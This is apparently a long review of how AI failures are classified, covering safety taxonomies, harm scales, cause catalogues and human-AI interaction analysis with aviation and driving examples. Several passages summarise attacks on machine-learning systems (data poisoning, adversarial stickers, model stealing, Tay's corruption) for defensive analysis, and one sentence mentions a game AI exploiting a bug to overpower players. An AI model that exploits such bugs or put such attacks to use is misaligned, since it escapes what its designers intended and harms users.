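| GPT-5.4 | 0.737 | 0.541 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.720 | 0.451 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.667 | 0.487 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.647 | 0.338 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.644 | 0.343 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.634 | 0.431 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.546 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.308 | 0.109 |

Every model scores lower on S than on standard measures, and Chang and colleagues conclude that the standard measures overstate reliability. The size of the gap is weak evidence for that conclusion, because S is a harsher scale and the small constant affects how harsh it is. They report that the scores stayed the same when they varied the constant across four orders of magnitude, but this is hard to reconcile with their formula. With a constant of 0.001, the formula would give nearly 0.6 instead of 0.39 for naming the wrong controller.

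The model rankings and the controllers' judgements provide better evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks sixth on F1 but fourth on S, so the choice of measure could change which model a team picks. When controllers rated how acceptable 200 outputs were, their ratings correlated more strongly with S (0.68) than with F1 (0.44).

The weights made little difference, since giving every detail the same weight changed no model's score by more than 0.02. Conditions mattered much more. GPT-5.4 would score 0.71 if the scoring did not require them. A team in another field might therefore get much of the benefit by listing the details an output must contain, before surveying any experts.

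Adding rules and worked examples to the prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score to 0.707. Ordinary further training raised Qwen3-8B's score to 0.515, and training that gave more weight to critical details raised it to 0.686.

In a separate test, models judged readbacks, in which pilots repeat an instruction so that the controller can catch mistakes. Chang and colleagues constructed 1,000 readbacks, 300 correct and 700 with errors of "high", "critical" or "extreme" risk. They counted a dangerous downgrade whenever a model rated the risk too low. GPT-4o mini did this for 45.9% of all readbacks, or about two-thirds of the faulty ones. The figure for Qwen-Plus was 4.9%, although the two models had nearly the same S.

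A low rate of dangerous downgrades is not enough either, since a model could achieve it by rating every readback extreme. Before further training, Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 3.1% but chose the right level for only 24.4% of the readbacks. After training, it chose the right level for 93.6%, but its rate of dangerous downgrades rose to 8.0%.

The researchers warn that artificial errors in fixed proportions cannot show how often a model would fail in live traffic, and that the weights express relative importance, not the probability of an accident. They ran the models in April and May 2026, so the scores may not hold for newer models. Both tests treat the controller's instruction as correct. If a controller mistakenly cleared two aircraft to use the same runway, a model that extracted both clearances perfectly would get full marks.

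### Classifying by the harm that results

Other researchers start from harm that has already happened. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, set out a framework for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They count harm as AI harm only if it would not have occurred without the AI system's behaviour. Harm can meet this condition even if the system did not fail. The condition excludes the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi, which happened because staff did not apply the brakes after a maintenance check.

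Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had occurred. In one case, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might call this harm to the fans or the referee, and others a mere inconvenience.

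For tangible harm, they also distinguish actual harm from near misses and more distant possibilities. Suppose a self-driving car fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. The same failure is a harm event if the car injures a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps out of the way, and only a "harm issue" if the junction is empty.

A severity scale can remove much of this luck by counting harm that nearly occurred, as an earlier CSET scale does. Under that scale, described in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, an incident is "severe" if a small number of people were gravely injured or killed, or almost were. An incident in which a pedestrian jumps clear could therefore get the same rating as one in which the pedestrian dies.

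The AI Incident Tracker, run by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), rates reported harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, it has 13 types of harm, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic":

- physical harm, and damage to infrastructure, property or the environment
- financial loss
- toxic or malicious content
- differential treatment, and harm to human or civil rights, democratic norms or privacy
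- psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse

The tracker covers about 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of a given type, so a near miss is likely to fall into that category.

The research group MIT FutureTech defined the five levels for a survey of experts, basing its definitions partly on the tracker's scale. The table gives three of its ten types of harm.

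| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
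| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance or global loss of privacy |

The bands are wide, and a loss of $50 billion fits none of them. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which describes the tool behind the tracker, says that the levels measure severity only within each type. An engineer therefore can't use them to decide whether a "substantial" loss of privacy is as bad as a "substantial" number of casualties.

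Language models assign the ratings. In the version Mylius describes, a model first summarises the reports and lists the harms. In a second request, a model rates each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two levels away from a human's.

People also disagree about the ratings. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated 10 incidents for 10 types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models' ratings matched the reviewers' later consensus at least as closely as the reviewers' original ratings had matched each other, but that is a low standard. Ten incidents are also too few to estimate agreement precisely.

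### What designers can learn from harm scales

Records of harm are most useful to a designer at the start of a hazard analysis. STPA begins with a list of losses to avoid, and the 13 types could remind a team that has thought only about injuries to consider privacy or discrimination. The incidents can also help a team justify putting a loss on the list, because they show that such harm has happened.

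The scale is much less helpful for choosing a remedy. If a car kills one pedestrian, the physical harm is "substantial" by MIT FutureTech's definitions, whether the camera was dirty, the detector missed the person or the brakes failed. To find out what to change, the designer has to trace the events back from the harm.

The tracker also can't provide failure rates, because people report incidents voluntarily and the reports don't show how many systems ran without trouble. Even trends are hard to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. In the same data, incidents involving systems that generate video, voices or images have increased so much since 2022 that they now make up around half of the total. The share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness could therefore have fallen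 even if the number of those incidents had not.

Because the tracker rates individual incidents, it also leaves out harm that builds up gradually across many events. The "integration harm" category in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) includes several cases that are hard to attribute to one event. It covers unintended harm from a system that works as intended but does not suit its setting. For example, Starbucks used software to match staff shifts to expected customer numbers, which left workers with unpredictable hours and incomes.

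Chicago's police adopted ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, in 2016. Over the next six years it led to about 70 dispatches a day, roughly doubling the earlier number, and officers took longer to reach 911 callers. An alert could correctly report a gunshot and still contribute to this harm by taking officers away from other calls. To anticipate the delays, a designer would have had to compare the expected number of alerts with the number of officers available.

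## Classifying by cause, accidental or deliberate

Harm scales do little to help designers choose a repair, so other taxonomies classify failures by cause. Many start by separating failures that somebody caused on purpose from those that nobody intended.

### Attacks and accidents in one list

Researchers had mostly listed attacks on machine learning separately from its accidental failures. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, put both in one taxonomy. The team, from Microsoft and Harvard, calls a failure intentional if an attacker is trying to change the system's answers, infer private training data or steal the algorithm. In an unintentional failure, there is no attacker, and the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The taxonomy has 11 intentional entries and 6 unintended ones, including these:

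| Kind | Entry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Perturbation attack | Someone adds noise to an X-ray image, and the model's prediction changes from normal to abnormal |
| Intentional | Poisoning attack | Researchers added malicious records to a drug-dosing model's training data, at a rate of 8%, and changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients |
| Intentional | Model stealing | Researchers copied a credit-risk model in 10 minutes with 1,150 queries |
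| Unintended | Side effects | A robot that gets a reward only for moving a box knocks over a vase in its path |
| Unintended | Common corruption | Fog, noise or a change in contrast makes an image classifier much less accurate |
| Unintended | Incomplete testing | Developers prepare for a stop sign that an attacker has altered, but not for one that the wind has knocked down |

Siva Kumar and colleagues also record whether each attack requires unauthorised access. Seven of the 11 don't. Anyone who can use the system can send it a misleading image or feed it bad examples, so passwords and permissions offer little protection. The team wanted to make this clear because developers and lawyers tended to picture these attacks as ordinary ones, such as data theft.

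Microsoft used the taxonomy to change how it develops software. It required its engineers to prepare a threat model, an analysis of who might attack a system and how, before releasing anything that used machine learning. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is the guide for these reviews. It suggests questions such as how the team would know if someone had tampered with its data, and whether it could trace a bad record to the point where it entered the dataset. For each threat, it lists a similar attack on conventional software, a severity rating and possible countermeasures. For instance, it rates an attack that forces a particular wrong label as "critical" and one that causes random wrong labels as "important".

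Marshall and colleagues (2019) also wrote a "bug bar", which security staff use to sort newly discovered problems by type and urgency. It covers only the deliberate half of the taxonomy. An engineer who found that a pedestrian detector fails in fog could therefore find the problem in the taxonomy but not in the bug bar. Microsoft's later guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, recommends that threat models also include accidental misuse, such as users accepting wrong answers because the design makes errors hard to spot.

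### Pai's objection

In December 2019, the safety researcher Peter Ladkin posted a link to the taxonomy on the System Safety mailing list. Ganesh Pai, who later helped define the hazard contribution modes, objected to the taxonomy's structure in the thread *Failure Modes in ML*. He wrote that many of the entries are failure modes of components, but others are failures in the process of developing those components, and so are potential causes of the component failures (Pai, 2019). In the same thread, Jones (2019) suggested calling the paper a "brief list" of some failure modes.

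"Incomplete testing" supports Pai's objection. It describes something a team did, and a detector may work well after poor testing. It isn't quite a cause either, because skipping the fog tests does not make a detector worse in fog. It only means the team releases the detector without knowing about the problem.

"Common corruption" is harder to classify because it combines an outside condition (fog) with a weakness in the component (the model performs badly in fog) and doesn't specify the effect on the output. The detector might miss a person, report one who isn't there or mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist. Some of the attacks are also hard to classify. Poisoning is a cause, since it happens during training. Model stealing need not involve any wrong output, because the thief wants the model's normal answers.

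The mixture causes trouble if an analyst copies the entries into the failure mode column of an FMEA table. For a pedestrian detector, the result might look like this:

| Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|
| Common corruption | Misses a pedestrian in fog |
| Distributional shift | Misses a pedestrian in fog |
| Incomplete testing | Misses a pedestrian in fog |

All three rows describe the same event. If fog makes the detector miss 2 in every 10,000 pedestrians and the analyst enters that rate in each row, the total will be 6 in every 10,000. The effect column also lists the detector's failure, where the analyst should record that the car does not brake. None of the rows would prompt anyone to consider late detection.

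A single row avoids the double counting:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | The training set has few foggy images |
| Failure mode | Misses a pedestrian |
| Effect | The car does not brake |
| Existing checks | Image tests, but none in fog |

The mixture matters much less outside such a table. Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote for developers, lawyers and policymakers who needed a shared vocabulary, and "incomplete testing" is a good reminder in a design review.

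### Operators, intentions and life-cycle stages

Other schemes divide causes differently. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, consider US Navy weapons that use machine learning. They use three categories of failure, which they credit to a 2017 paper by José Faria:

- Faulty output: the system's predictions are biased, skewed or uncertain.
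- Human-machine problems: operators trust the system too much or too little, ignore it, misunderstand it or introduce errors.
- Attack: an adversary takes over the system, corrupts its results, shuts it down or gains access to its information.

This taxonomy has a separate category for operators, which the Microsoft taxonomy lacks. But its categories overlap, because "faulty output" describes what went wrong and "attack" describes who was responsible. If an adversary biases a system's predictions by planting false training records, the failure belongs in both.

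Nagy and Miller add a separate list of 31 root causes, compiled by Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School. In one example, someone labels the height of a point on a weapon's route as 1,500 feet instead of 1,500 metres, so the weapon is likely to fly into the ground. They multiply the 31 causes by "at least 15" weapon functions to get at least 465 combinations for the Navy's safety reviewers to assess. However, their own table has only 13 functions, which would give 403 combinations, and the total gives little indication of how many are plausible.

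Even with two lists, failures are hard to separate from causes, and operators' excessive trust appears in both. *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) likewise includes problems of trust among both failure modes and root causes. Listing them twice is reasonable if the analyst states which system each list describes. An operator who accepts every recommendation has failed as a member of the human-AI team and is also a cause of failure for the weapon as a whole.

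Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, avoid having to choose one category by giving each failure four kinds of label:

| Dimension | Labels |
|---|---|
| Consequences | Physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural, affecting individuals, corporations or communities |
| Agency | Accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious |
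| Preventability | Trivially preventable, preventable with some difficulty, preventable with great difficulty, or unpreventable |
| Life-cycle stage | Concept, design, development, testing, operation or decommissioning |

In one taxonomy, a failure is accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and negligent if somebody could have. An intentional failure is deliberate but not malicious. The Starbucks scheduling software, for example, is labelled "negligent", "trivially preventable" and "design". The last label is the life-cycle stage at which the problem entered, and it is probably the most useful one for a designer because it identifies the step that needs to change. Inadequate testing also fits here, as a stage rather than a failure mode.

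Agency is harder to judge, and Scott and Yampolskiy accept that their labels for it are partly subjective. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, learned from Twitter users and was making racist remarks within hours. Scott and Yampolskiy label this failure accidental, whereas Siva Kumar and colleagues list it as a poisoning attack. Both labels are defensible, because users deliberately taught Tay to be abusive but Microsoft did not intend this. An analyst who thinks Microsoft should have expected such users would choose "negligent". Scott and Yampolskiy give two labels to the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when US share prices briefly plunged. They call it accidental because trading programs were not ready for a large volume of strategically placed trades, and malicious because of the intent behind those trades.

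Attacks made up a small share of early incident reports. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) counts 8 cases with some malicious intent among 92 incidents in a public database. Six involved human attackers. In the other two, the possible malicious party was the AI system itself, such as a video game opponent that exploited a bug to overpower human players. The true share of attacks could be higher because victims may not notice or report them, and a count from 2021 is weak evidence about attacks on today's systems.

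### When the data change

"Distributional shift", one of the unintended entries in the Microsoft taxonomy, covers several causes that call for different responses. Suppose x is an input, such as a camera image, and y is the correct answer. The training examples follow a joint probability distribution:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y)

Statisticians distinguish three types of shift according to which part of this changes after training:

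- In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(x) changes, but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. A sign reader that learned from dry roads may go into service in a snowy region. It meets many more snow-covered signs, but a 50 sign under snow still means 50.
- In prior shift, the frequency of each answer P(y) changes, but the things themselves look the same as before. This happens when a pedestrian detector moves from city streets to motorways, where pedestrians are rare.
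- In concept shift, the correct answer for a given input, P(y | x), changes. If a country switched from miles to kilometres per hour but kept the design of its signs, the same image of a 50 sign would call for a different speed.

Prior shift can make a detector hazardous even if it recognises people as well as before. Suppose it finds 99% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 1% of images that contain none. If one image in five contains a pedestrian, 96% of its alarms are correct. If only one in a thousand does, the figure falls to 9%, and a car that brakes hard at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind it.

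A team can look for covariate shift by comparing new images with the training images, without labelling the new ones. This comparison would not reveal the concept shift in the example, because the signs look the same as before, so somebody has to check the answers. Siva Kumar and colleagues illustrate distributional shift with two simulated agents that had learned to avoid lava but failed when researchers moved it slightly. This is closest to covariate shift, since the lava was just as dangerous and only its position had changed.

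Real changes often combine more than one type of shift. A new city may have different weather, fewer pedestrians and different traffic rules, so a team that finds one type should still check for the others.

### Burton's causal chain

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adapts the chain of faults, errors and failures from Avižienis and colleagues to trained models. For the detector that fails in fog, the chain might run as follows:

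1. The cause is a limitation in the training data or the model's design, such as too few foggy images.
2. This leads to an insufficiency in the trained model, which generalises poorly to fog.
3. A triggering condition, in this case real fog, exposes the insufficiency.
4. The model makes an error and misses a pedestrian in an image.
5. Later processing does not make up for the error, so the system fails in a way that can lead to an unsafe action. Here the car keeps going towards the pedestrian.

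The team can intervene at any of these steps. It might add training data, keep the car off foggy roads or check the camera's results against radar. An error does not have to become a failure. Burton sets the requirement for a pedestrian detector over a sequence of images, so the system can tolerate an occasional miss.

Burton applies the chain in a table similar to an FMEA, with separate columns for the error, the insufficiency and the cause. These are four of its rows, slightly simplified:

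| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure during design | Measure during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a pedestrian | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensors |
| Misses a pedestrian | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to small changes in the input | Training on deliberately altered images | Certificates of how large a change the model can withstand |
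| Reports a pedestrian who is not there | Poor generalisation | Distributional shift | None listed | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |
| Gives the wrong class | Unreliable confidence values | Poorly calibrated scores | Rescaling of the scores | None listed |

The separate columns largely resolve Pai's objection, but the vocabulary can still confuse readers. Burton uses "failure modes" for the insufficiencies, while an analyst who classifies outputs would use it for the errors. Teams that combine the two kinds of worksheet need to agree on one meaning for the term.

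The chain also depends on the quality of the requirements. It describes dangerous errors, so it has no obvious place for the lane-keeping function that correctly measures its distance to the wrong markings. Burton says a safety case needs a separate argument that the requirements are adequate, but does not develop one. The chain also excludes faults in the hardware or conventional software that runs the model, since existing standards cover them.

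### Catalogues of concerns and faults

Several teams have published longer catalogues of causes. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, apply one to a driverless regional train. They define AI safety concerns as underlying, AI-specific issues that may make a system less safe. Each concern belongs to one or more stages of the system's life. Inaccurate labels, for instance, enter with the training data, while data drift appears after release. The project team removes concerns that do not apply, such as problems with synthetic data if it uses none, and adds any new ones it discovers.

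These concerns fall at different points on Burton's chain. Inaccurate labels are a cause, and lack of robustness is an insufficiency. Lack of explainability need not produce any error, but it makes errors harder to trace. Pai's objection therefore applies to this catalogue too, though with less force, because Schnitzer and colleagues do not present the concerns as failure modes, and they break each one down until the team can check it. For the train, they break lack of robustness down into questions about particular conditions, such as fog and heavy rain.

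The terminology is more misleading in *AI Hazard Management* (2023), an earlier framework that Schnitzer also worked on. It uses "AI hazards" to mean the root causes of AI risks. An engineer who copied these into an ordinary hazard log could list mislabelled images next to a train approaching people on the track. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which merges published lists of AI risks, includes the framework among its sources. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) derives its causes of risk from the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

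In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied recorded faults in software for AI agents, in which a language model plans a series of steps and uses other programs to carry them out. They sampled 385 faults from 13,602 problem reports and fixes in 40 public projects. They classified each fault by type, symptom and root cause, identifying 34 types, 12 categories of symptom and 12 categories of cause.

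The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was a mismatch in data formats, for example when a model's output does not have the structure that the next program expects. Changes in other software that the project relied on came next, at 21.9%. Both are problems in the connections between a model and other software, which engineers can inspect much more easily than the model's weights.

Because the labels are separate, Shah and colleagues could measure how often they occur together. The "confidence" of a rule linking symptom X to cause Y is the share of faults with symptom X that also have cause Y. One rule links endless loops to a badly set stopping condition. A developer whose agent is stuck in a loop could check that condition first, though the researchers warn that these associations do not prove causation.

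Their sample is also limited to closed reports and accepted fixes, so failures that nobody managed to explain are likely to be missing. The percentages describe the faults that developers repair and may not represent failures in general.

### Causes that nobody can isolate

Even with a complete catalogue, some failures would have more than one possible cause. In Burton's table, a missed pedestrian can result from poor generalisation or lack of robustness, and poor generalisation can also produce false alarms and wrong labels. An analyst counting failures by cause has to assign such a failure to one cause or split it among several.

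It may also be impossible to tell which causes were at work. Suppose a team adds foggy images to the training set, retrains the detector and finds that it misses fewer people. The lack of foggy images probably contributed to the problem, but a different model or a better camera might also have solved it. Retraining can also change the model's behaviour in other ways, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the added images. Burton notes that a lack of explainability limits causal analysis.

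In the mailing-list thread, Hunter (2019) compared machine-learning failures to what the safety standard IEC 61508 calls systematic failures, which have a deterministic link to a cause. For machine learning, the causes would be the learning process, the environment and the data. Ladkin (2019) doubted that the link is deterministic, since the calculations involve trillions of rounded numbers and nobody can work out the effect of the rounding.

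Hunter's comparison works better for a model that stops learning before release. Engineers can usually reproduce a mistake by giving the model the same image, which lets them study the failure and test a repair, though they may still not know which training examples caused the mistake. As Hunter pointed out, a model that keeps learning in service can acquire new faults after validation.

Listing several suspected causes in an FMEA, with the evidence for each, is safer than naming one with confidence. A team that blames the training data alone could fix the data and close the row while the detector still misses people.

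### One weakness, met by accident or exploited

Separating accidents from attacks has a related problem, because both can expose the same weakness. Burton's "robustness" covers bad weather and sensor noise as well as deliberate manipulation. A patch of snow and an attacker's sticker might both cause a car's sign recognition system to misread a speed limit of 50 as 80. Siva Kumar and colleagues would put the snow under "common corruption" and the sticker under "adversarial example in physical domain", although the output, the effect on the car and perhaps the remedy are the same.

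The distinction still matters for estimating likelihood. If only one pattern in a million fools the sign reader, ordinary dirt will seldom produce it. But an attacker can search for that pattern on a computer and print it on any number of stickers. Ladkin argues that cybersecurity risk has no measurable probability. A low error rate in road tests is therefore weak evidence that the sign reader would withstand an attack.

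Some defences also work against only one of the two causes. Marshall and colleagues suggest a minimum time between queries, which slows down attackers who test altered images one after another but does not prevent failures caused by snow. An analyst can handle both causes by entering the weakness once, estimating how often natural conditions would trigger it, and separately assessing what an attacker would need to know and be able to do to exploit it.

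## Classifying by the points where people and AI exchange information

An engineer can look for problems between operators and machines by listing a design's interaction points, which are the places where information or control passes between a person and an AI component, and asking how each one could fail. Nagy and Miller's taxonomy has a category for these problems, but it doesn't help an engineer find where in a design they could arise.

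Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method for doing this while a system is still being designed. "Left shifting" means moving work earlier in a project, or further left on a timeline. Their method covers only failures that arise because one team member is an AI system. They expect engineers to keep using established methods for display design and overall safety.

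### Paired decision loops

The method builds on a 2022 model by LaMonica, Drnec and Miller, who studied teams of people and machines in military air operations. The model represents each member of a team by an observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised the loop from his studies of fighter combat and military history. Blaha, in *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, describes its four stages:

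- Observe: gather information from the surroundings and from other people or machines.
- Orient: combine it with existing knowledge to form a picture of the situation.
- Decide: choose a course of action, or go back for more information.
- Act: carry out the choice, whose results become new observations.

Blaha defines a similar loop for machines, in which sensors supply the observations and algorithms take the place of experience. In the paired model, the person and the machine each follow their own loop and exchange information.

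Blaha describes two ways to connect the loops. In the first, the person and the machine work in parallel, and a message from one becomes another input the next time the other observes. There may be a delay before the recipient reads the message and another before it affects a decision. In the second, the output of one is the direct input of the other. Satellite operators work this way because they see the satellite only through a machine, so they have little to check a misleading display against.

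The loops can also run at very different speeds. Couch and Miller (2025), in *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, say that a person can take seconds to minutes to complete a loop, while an AI agent could be much faster. They conclude that AI cannot speed up a decision if a person takes part in every stage of it. As a compromise, they suggest that people supervise the lower-level steps and make the higher-level decisions themselves. For example, a pilot could supervise the software as it combines sensor readings, but personally decide whether another aircraft is friendly.

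Larwood and colleagues found two gaps in the 2022 work. Engineers could not use it within a defined process that also identifies each failure's impact. The work illustrated specific failures but did not provide a structured taxonomy, which Larwood and colleagues consider necessary for assuring complex systems.

### The five steps

To fill these gaps, they propose the following procedure:

1. Draw an activity diagram with a lane for each person or subsystem, showing who does what and in what order.
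2. Find every arrow that crosses between a person's lane and an AI component's lane. These are the interaction points. In the paired loops, each arrow ends at the receiver's "observe" stage.
3. Apply a general list of failure modes to each interaction point.
4. Reword the relevant modes to suit the application.
5. Trace each failure mode back to its causes and forward to its effects on the whole system.

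The general failure modes come from "lenses", each of which is one point of view on the interaction. Larwood and colleagues describe two lenses for an AI system that gives information to a person, one concerning the machine's behaviour and the other the person's intentions. They don't expect either to be complete, but they think using several will make analysts question their assumptions.

### Six questions about the machine

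The machine lens consists of six questions. The illustrative examples in the table concern an AI system that recommends the order in which aircraft should land.

| Property | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable response to an input from a given distribution? | Controllers find 95% of sequences acceptable on calm days but only 70% on windy days |
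| Bias | Do the unacceptable responses follow a persistent pattern? | Most of the bad sequences put a small aircraft too close behind a large one |
| Variability | How constant is the response when the same input is repeated? | Two requests with identical data produce two different sequences |
| Stability | How much does the output change after a small change in the input? | An arrival estimate changes by two seconds, and the whole sequence changes |
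| Uncertainty | How does the system handle inputs of differing confidence, and how does it report confidence in its output? | The AI treats a rough fuel estimate as exact and gives no warning |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gracefully near or just beyond the edge of the design domain? | Sequences are good in winds up to 35 knots and useless at 36 |

Larwood and colleagues ask for "acceptable" responses instead of "correct" ones because some tasks have no single right answer. They have image generators in mind, but the same is true of landing sequences, since several might be equally safe.

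Accuracy and bias are easy to confuse. Suppose two systems each produce 5 bad sequences in 100. If one system's mistakes are scattered and the other's all involve small aircraft, the two are equally accurate, but only the second is biased. Controllers could learn to check for that pattern, but the pilots of small aircraft would be at risk every time.

Variability is also different from instability. A language model that chooses its words partly at random can give different answers to the same question, but a system with no randomness can still be unstable. Larwood and colleagues give the example of a light that is green when a reading is above 50% and red otherwise. If the reading hovers around 50%, the light keeps changing. A designer could fix this with hysteresis, such as switching to green only above 55% and back to red only below 45%. They note that such a fix is not always possible,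 and that attackers exploit a similar weakness in modern AI systems.

An engineer must examine many outputs to answer most of the six questions. A controller who sees one bad sequence, for example, can't tell whether bias or variability caused it. The six properties are therefore closer to Burton's insufficiencies than to the failure modes in a HAZOP table. Rewording the properties for the application brings them closer to something an operator could observe, such as a sequence that has changed three times in a minute.

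### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

For the human side, Larwood and colleagues ask whether the user intends to use the AI's output as the designer intended. They sort the answers into use, misuse, abuse and disuse without defining these terms. The terms come from *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people work with automation.

| Term | Meaning | Example with the landing system |
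|---|---|---|
| Use | Operators choose to switch automation on or off | A controller switches the system on for the morning rush |
| Misuse | Operators rely on automation too much | A controller accepts a bad sequence without checking it |
| Disuse | Operators leave automation unused when it would help | A controller ignores a good sequence |
| Abuse | Designers automate a function, or managers introduce automation, without due regard for its effect on people's performance | Managers cut the number of controllers until nobody has time to check the sequences |

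Misuse and disuse have a long history. In one case of misuse, the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Abuse doesn't fit well in a classification based on the user's intentions, because the people at fault are designers and managers. A team that didn't know the 1997 definition might also take "abuse" to mean deliberate harm by the user and choose the wrong remedy. Parasuraman and Riley point out that abuse can promote misuse and disuse, so if managers have left controllers no time to check the sequences, retraining the controllers is unlikely to help much.

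"Misuse" is ambiguous too. Larwood and colleagues worry about people using AI systems beyond their intended scope, which is different from relying on them too much. A controller who used the landing system to plan departures would be going beyond its intended scope but might still check every answer.

### The landing sequence

Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method on a fictional airport, inspired by a real incident that did not involve AI. On 21 December 2023, a Boeing 787 with 301 people on board abandoned its approach to Birmingham in strong winds, and its crew declared a fuel emergency. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch describes what followed in *Boeing 787-8, G-TUIB* (2025). A controller told the crew to expect to fly 25 nautical miles before landing. A second controller knew about the emergency but put another aircraft ahead of the 787, because that aircraft was already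 on the radio frequency.

An internal investigation concluded that this controller faced a complex situation with a high workload and missed the chance to give the 787 priority. The 787 flew 53 nautical miles and landed with 1,250 kg of fuel, below its final reserve of 1,911 kg. The AAIB estimates that the extra distance used about 400 kg, so the aircraft would have landed below its reserve even without the detour.

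In the fictional version, an AI system recommends changes to the landing schedule to keep one delay from spreading to other flights. An aircraft then requests an unplanned landing. The controller and the AI each assess the situation and work out where to fit the aircraft into the schedule, and the controller chooses between the two plans.

Larwood and colleagues concentrate on the point where the display shows the recommended sequence and the controller reads it. Information passes from the machine's "decide" stage to the controller's "observe" stage. They list three specialised failure modes for this point:

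| General failure mode | Specialised failure mode |
|---|---|
| The output is unstable | The recommended sequence changes frequently |
| The output is not understandable in time | The controller cannot understand the recommendation |
| The output is not understandable in time | The controller needs too much time to understand the recommendation |

They then trace the incomprehensible recommendation in both directions:

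| Part of the analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Upstream causes | Data at the edge of the operating conditions make the AI perform worse (robustness), or small changes in the data keep altering the sequence (stability) |
| Failure at the interaction point | The controller cannot understand the recommendation |
| Immediate effect | The AI gives no help with the decision |
| Later effects | The controller starts to ignore the AI (disuse), or accepts its recommendations without understanding them (misuse) |
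| Mitigations for the cause | Warn the controller near the edge of the operational design domain, or design the AI for a wider range of conditions than it should meet |
| Mitigations for the later effects | Train controllers to judge when to trust the AI, make its output easier to understand, and monitor how often they accept its recommendations |

Larwood and colleagues accept that the warning could be difficult to build, because it may be hard to detect when conditions are near the edge of the domain. Misuse and disuse also need separate attention, since a campaign that persuaded controllers to trust the AI more could reduce disuse but increase misuse.

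Instability is a failure mode in the first of these tables and a cause in the second. A constantly changing sequence is a failure of the AI's output, and it can cause a failure when the controller tries to read that output. Johnson's lists treat operators' excessive trust similarly.

### Gaps in the method

None of the six questions would lead an analyst to the failure that Larwood and colleagues trace in most detail. A recommendation could be accurate, stable and well within the design domain, yet take 40 seconds to understand when the controller has only 20. The analyst would have to apply the HAZOP guide word "late" to the controller's understanding as well as to the recommendation's arrival on screen, which might be on time.

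Larwood and colleagues say that their questions are not exhaustive and that engineers should adapt the method to each application. They propose further lenses, such as timing, human factors and security. An incomplete list is reasonable for a design aid, because a team can easily add a question, but it is less satisfactory for assurance, which was their reason for wanting a structured taxonomy. A team could apply all the published questions to every interaction point and still miss the main failure in the worked example.

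Timing mattered in the real incident too. Before the 787 went to Birmingham, its crew asked to land at East Midlands Airport. The controller there refused at 07:31, because airport staff had said they could accept only smaller aircraft. At 07:36, another unit at the airport said the airport could take a 787. The controller called the aircraft at 07:40 but got no response, and a minute later the crew received approval to fly to Birmingham. This exchange was between people, but an AI system that gave correct advice nine minutes late could have had the same effect.

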